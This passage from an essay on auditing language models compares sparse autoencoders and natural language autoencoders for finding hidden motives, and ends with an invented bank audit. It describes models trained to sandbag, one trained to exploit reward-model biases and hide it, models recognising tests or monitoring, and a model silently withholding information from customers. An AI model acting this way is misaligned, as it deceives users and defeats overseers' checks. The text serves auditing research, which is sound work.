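The blue team did not use SAEs during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They thought SAEs showed some promise, but found no strong evidence that using SAEs would have helped the blue team win.

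Analysts read a list of labels very differently when they already know whether the model is sandbagging. Suppose a model answers every question on a test, but its most active feature is labelled "refusal". An analyst who knows the model is benign will assume the label is inaccurate, or that the feature responds to something in the wording of the questions. A blind auditor looking for sandbagging could easily conclude that the model is secretly refusing to do its best. The blue team had already accused three benign models because of evidence that looked suspicious, and a list of labels would have given them more evidence of that kind.

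### Descriptions instead of features

In May 2026, Anthropic published a test that compared SAEs directly with natural language autoencoders, the method behind the activation verbalizer in its Mythos Preview investigation. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short passages of ordinary text, and the reconstructor turns this description into an activation ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to minimise the average of

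‖h − ĥ‖²

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions often contain false details. The verbalizer's description of one activation included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared at only one.

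The researchers tested the auditor on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. This model was first trained on invented research about 52 biases shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward model biases, and finding the chocolate habit alone did not count as success.

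In earlier work on this model, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented research, but failed with one trained without it. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the SAE and the natural language autoencoder only on generic text.

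Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs with the new method and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise report that SAEs did not reliably improve success rates, with or without the training data. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

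At a 13% success rate per run, ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But the grader in this test knew the right answer. An auditor of a real model wouldn't, and would need some other way to tell which of the ten reports was right.

The choice of layer probably helped the new method. The researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had found signs of reward-model bias. A version trained at a later layer mentioned many of the model's habits but not the bias behind them. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

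The verbalizer also began as a copy of the planted model, so it had already learned about the invented research. When its output mentions reward-model bias, that information may come from the activation, or the activation may just trigger something the verbalizer learned in training. The difference matters a great deal for a claim about what the model was representing at that moment, but not much for an auditor who only wants a lead. Running the same verbalizer on activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was never trained on the invented research, would help separate the two explanations.

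The verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the verbalizer to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. SAEs need less compute, so auditors can run them on much more text.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description is specific enough to pick out an activation, not that the description is right about the activation's role.

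They imagine a two-part description, in which the activation occurs around words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Someone could then delete the second part, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction might be just as good. Only an experiment that changes the activation could show which claim is true.

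Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence of this sort. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed the reward to a penalty in the verbalizer's description, converted the edit into a steering vector, and applied it. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the activation affects the answer, but argue that the activation could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

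The objection seems right about what reconstruction can prove, and much of it also applies to the detection scores of SAE labels. But SAE features have the advantage that an auditor can ablate each one's fixed direction and compare the effect with controls. To test a sentence that way, the auditor first has to pass it through the reconstructor.

The objection matters less when auditors use natural language autoencoders as a source of leads. In the reward-model test, where the researchers knew the right answer, the autoencoders' descriptions led auditors to it more often than the SAE did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best for ordinary behaviour, where auditors need it least. Auditors can test a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour by experiment, but they can check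 one about a hidden motive against a known answer only in models where someone planted the motive.

### How realistic are planted behaviours?

The models in AuditBench learned their behaviours from small, focused sets of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerges gradually from long, varied training may be harder to find.

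The success of the black-box tools may also depend on this kind of training. When the model that favours Anthropic researchers had to write a user's message, it often wrote one from somebody who claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent an excellent clue, but about the training data. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. A real model with a bad habit may not have been trained on a concentrated set of documents about that habit, so the tools may have no such clue to find.

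SAEs might also do better on real cases because a developer can train one on the model it is auditing, as Anthropic did with a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goodfire trained its SAE on the ordinary Llama model, so it may have no feature for something that a modified version learned later. But the SAE in the reward-model test had features for the planted habits and still did not reveal the motive behind them, so a closer match may not be enough.

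The sandbagging models also differ from models that sandbag for their own reasons, because the red team trained them directly to underperform. They didn't need to reason about underperforming, so auditors had no such reasoning to read. Taylor and colleagues say that a model with its own reasons might be easier to catch because it thinks about its strategy, or harder because it adapts when auditors try to draw out its abilities.

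Planting one behaviour can accidentally introduce others. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models often finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. This happened in about 20% of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost always with models that had received the stronger concealment training. The cause was a bug in the training data, where on average 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

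Even with clean data, the results depend heavily on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. Tools that helped the agent with the easiest models often made it less successful on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their four types of model is closest to a future model with a real problem, so they recommend testing tools on all four.

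## What should an auditor require before relying on a labelled feature?

A released model has no answer key, so readers of an audit have to judge its findings by the evidence behind them. The standards researchers have proposed for such evidence are mostly about interpretability in general, but they apply easily to labelled features.

### Proposed standards

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 governance documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that such rules increasingly presume evidence that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. Behavioural tests can't provide that evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for other claims, such as that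 a model has a certain capability. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text, so their reading of the rules is partly second-hand.

They propose that developers who already give outside evaluators early access to models should add three kinds of internal evidence for each claim:

- a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question
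- an ablation or patching experiment that identifies parts of the model the behaviour depends on
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, showing that the probe's direction or the relevant circuit emerged during that training.

SAE labels are not on the list, and the paper cites studies in which SAEs did worse than probes or random baselines. The evaluator, or another independent body, sets minimum results in advance, such as an AUC of at least 0.95 for the probe and an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations for the ablation. The evaluator then reruns everything on secure hardware within a fixed compute budget and publishes the outcome, even if the results don't hold up. Fixed thresholds and a duty to publish failures would also help with features, because they limit how far an auditor can search for a lucky result.

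The proposal has gaps. The deception probe in *AgentDecept* would pass an AUC threshold of 0.95, yet it missed most falsifying runs when set to raise few false alarms. The pilot also accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", such as refusing to help with bioweapons, which excludes the claims about hidden objectives that motivated the paper.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. They answer that agreement between three separate lines of evidence is harder to get by accident or by gaming. That is reasonable, although the lines aren't fully separate if the before-and-after comparison reuses the probe's direction. They add that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting weaker evidence.

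Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could be used to evaluate models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For a labelled feature, the auditor would say beforehand which result would count against the label, find the same mechanism again in new runs and on slightly different inputs, and use it to predict where the model will go wrong. They think many current claims are not falsifiable. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several different features can seem to control the same behaviour. Prediction may be the most useful of the three requirements for an audit, because outsiders can check a prediction about behaviour without access to the model's internals.

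The most specific requirements come from a *Case Study* of SAE features on the website of the mechanistic-validity project, which judges interpretability claims by criteria borrowed from fields such as neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory. It rates SAE features as a class between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", its lowest grades. The *Case Study* objects that it is circular to write a label from the passages that activate a feature most and then use the same passages to confirm it. It calls for tests on near misses instead, so a "deception" feature should stay inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions. It also asks whether ablating the feature affects related and unrelated tasks, whether a second SAE contains the feature, and whether a different kind of method finds the same thing.

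The overall grade seems a little harsh. The usual detection test scores a label on fresh passages, which avoids the circularity but not the blind spots those passages share with the original ones. The grade also describes typical features, whereas an auditor usually relies on one or two particular features, so the criteria are more useful as a checklist for those features.

### Who is in a position to check?

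Most of these checks require access to the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers in this position can say whether a feature result would support a claim, but they can't ablate the feature themselves or look for it in a second SAE.

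The report they reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. But models may recognise tests without researchers noticing, and according to Kumari, Anthropic thinks models may also understand how it monitors them better than researchers realise. Both problems weaken behavioural evidence and make internal evidence more attractive. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* points out that Anthropic's earlier pilot report on sabotage risk used no white-box methods.

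OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and real use, and auditor agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It doesn't describe SAE features or probes as part of any of them. But in November OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which analyses the internals of its models. Goodfire's main task is to help monitor and debug training, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

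Apollo Research, another of the four, will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". A feature reliable enough for Goodfire's debugging could be far too unreliable to support claims like these.

### A lead, a finding or a reassurance

An auditor can use a feature as a lead, meaning only that it suggests where to look. A bad lead wastes reading time. If 1,000 random transcripts contain 5 real problems and 1,000 transcripts flagged by a feature contain 50, the feature is very useful even though 95% of its flags are false, and it would be just as useful if its label were wrong. The auditor should still compare the feature with other ways of choosing transcripts, such as a keyword search, and record how many features they searched.

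An auditor who reports that a behaviour exists needs evidence that rules out other explanations. If the finding is about what the model did, such as deleting a test without mentioning it, the transcript is usually enough and the auditor hardly needs the feature. The feature matters more when the finding is about why the model acted as it did, which requires matched controls and an intervention. Missing some cases does little harm when the auditor only needs to show that a behaviour exists, because one well-established case is enough.

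Even a correct label may not tell the auditor which way the behaviour will change. OpenAI found that models with high rates of thinking about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. So an auditor who has shown that an evaluation-awareness feature is active can't conclude from that alone that the test results are too favourable.

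To use a feature as evidence that a behaviour is absent or rare, an auditor needs to know how often the feature fires when the behaviour is present, in the kind of conversation being audited and in the forms the behaviour might take there. High specificity is not evidence of this, because a feature that never fires also has no false alarms.

### Why an inactive feature is weak reassurance

A feature may be inactive because the model isn't doing what the label describes, but absorption, gaps in the SAE or a misleading label can also keep it inactive. Seth and Sankarapu's argument about behavioural tests therefore applies here too. A model that represents deception in a way the SAE doesn't capture leaves the same feature record as an honest one.

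Watching more features helps only to the extent that they miss different lies. Suppose each of ten deception features catches 30% of lies. If they miss lies independently, all ten will miss a given lie only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If they all respond to words such as "lied" and "tricked", they will miss the same lies, and 70% of lies will still go undetected. Several deception features failed at once in the *Secret Hitler* experiment, which suggests that this overlap is a real concern.

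Measuring sensitivity requires examples of the behaviour, and the auditor may have none. The auditor can use planted or instructed examples instead, but a feature that detects those may still miss deception that was neither planted nor instructed. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that a developer could train a model to produce the internal evidence evaluators look for.

Even a perfect detector can't find behaviour that doesn't occur in the sample. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000, an auditor who examines 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage.

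### An invented audit

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions about loans. A monitor that reads only the text has flagged 600 of the conversations as possibly misleading. The auditor takes 300 of them, adds 300 unflagged ones and compares which SAE features are active in each group. A feature labelled "withholding information from the user" stands out because it is active in 108 of the flagged conversations and 36 of the unflagged ones.

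The draft finding is that the model conceals information from customers. The auditor picked this feature from a list of thousands, so the difference in its activity between flagged and other conversations is probably exaggerated. For now, the auditor may write: "We are investigating whether the model withholds information, partly because a feature with this label was more active in flagged conversations." Before going further, the auditor writes down what each check should show if the feature represents concealment.

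**Held-out text.** The auditor repeats the comparison on the other 300 flagged conversations and 300 new unflagged ones. The feature is active in 93 of the flagged conversations and 39 of the unflagged ones, so the difference is smaller but still clear. Two people then read all 600 conversations without seeing the activations. They look for cases where the model had information the customer needed and left it out without saying so.

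| Held-out conversations | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information left out | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Nothing left out | 96 | 444 | 540 |
| Total | 132 | 468 | 600 |

The auditor can now report that the model left out needed information in 60 of these conversations. This finding rests on the readers' judgments and would hold without the SAE. The 10% rate in this sample doesn't apply to all conversations, because half of the sample had been flagged. Among the unflagged conversations, the readers found 12 cases in 300, or 4%.

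The feature is active in 60% of the conversations with an omission and 18% of those without one. But 96 of the 132 conversations in which it is active contain no omission, which makes the label look less convincing. The auditor may write that the feature is associated with omissions, but not that the model withheld something whenever the feature was active.

**Matched controls.** To find out what causes the false alarms, the auditor takes 200 questions about loans that have an early-repayment fee and runs each with four different instructions to the model:

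| Instruction | Answers in which the feature is active (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Leave out the fee and don't mention that you are doing so | 118 |
| Tell the customer that you can't discuss fees | 112 |
| Don't discuss insurance (which the customer hasn't asked about) | 22 |
| No special instruction | 18 |

The insurance control matches the prediction and shows that the feature doesn't simply respond to instructions about forbidden topics. But the second row contradicts the prediction. The feature is about as active when the model openly declines to answer as when it hides the fee, so the auditor can't use it to tell concealment from open refusal. The auditor rechecks the 96 false alarms and finds that in 61 of them the model had properly refused to share something, such as another customer's details.

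The auditor has to drop "concealment" as a description of the feature and claim only that it tends to be active when the model withholds information, whether or not the model tells the customer it is doing so. Without this check, an auditor could have cited 61 proper refusals as evidence of dishonesty.

**Ablation.** The narrower claim predicts that removing the feature will make the model pass on more information of both kinds. The auditor writes 200 new loan questions with no instruction about fees. The unmodified model leaves out the fee without saying so in 120 answers. With the feature ablated and the error term kept, the count falls to 96. The auditor also ablates, one at a time, 99 control features that are about as active on the same questions but have unrelated labels. These ablations leave between 104 and 133 omissions. If the chosen feature were no different from the controls,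 it would have the lowest count of the 100 only 1% of the time.

Ablating the feature hardly changes accuracy on general-knowledge questions, which falls from 84% to 83%. But the model then refuses only 171 of 200 requests for another customer's details, down from 198. This fits the narrower claim, and it also means the bank shouldn't remove the feature to make the model more open.

The auditor may now write that silent omissions in these scenarios depend partly on the feature, but not that the feature explains them, because 80% still occur without it.

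**The auditor should compare the feature with a simple baseline.** The readers also go through the first 600 conversations, and the auditor trains a linear probe on their judgments. With its threshold set to give the same 96 false alarms as the feature, the probe catches 51 of the 60 omissions in the held-out conversations, compared with 36 for the feature. If the bank wants to monitor for omissions, the auditor should recommend the probe. The auditor can still cite the feature for the ablation result, but has no reason to use it to count omissions.

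**A second SAE.** The developer trains another SAE on the same data from a different random start. One of its features matches the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 between decoder directions and 0.76 between encoder weights. Its label, "declining to give details", fits the narrower claim better than the original label did. Ablating this feature reduces the omissions from 120 to 99, again fewer than with any of the 99 controls. The auditor may write that the result doesn't depend on one training run. If no feature had matched, the ablation result would still stand, but the auditor would have to attribute it to a direction found by one particular SAE.

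The finding in the final report could read: "The model silently left out information that customers needed in 60 of 600 conversations, half of which a monitor had flagged. In test scenarios, such omissions depended partly on a feature that is also active when the model openly declines to share information."

The bank would then like the report to say that the problem doesn't occur in its Spanish-language service, because the feature is active in only 2 of 500 unflagged Spanish conversations. Such a low count suggests that the feature doesn't work properly in Spanish, much as the "living room" feature failed in French. In the unflagged English conversations, the feature was active in 33 of the 288 in which nothing was left out. At that rate, it should have been active in about 57 of the Spanish conversations even if the model left nothing out in any of them.

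The auditor therefore can't use the count as reassurance. If the readers read the 500 Spanish conversations and find no omissions, the auditor can report that the true omission rate is probably below about 0.6%, assuming the readers missed nothing.
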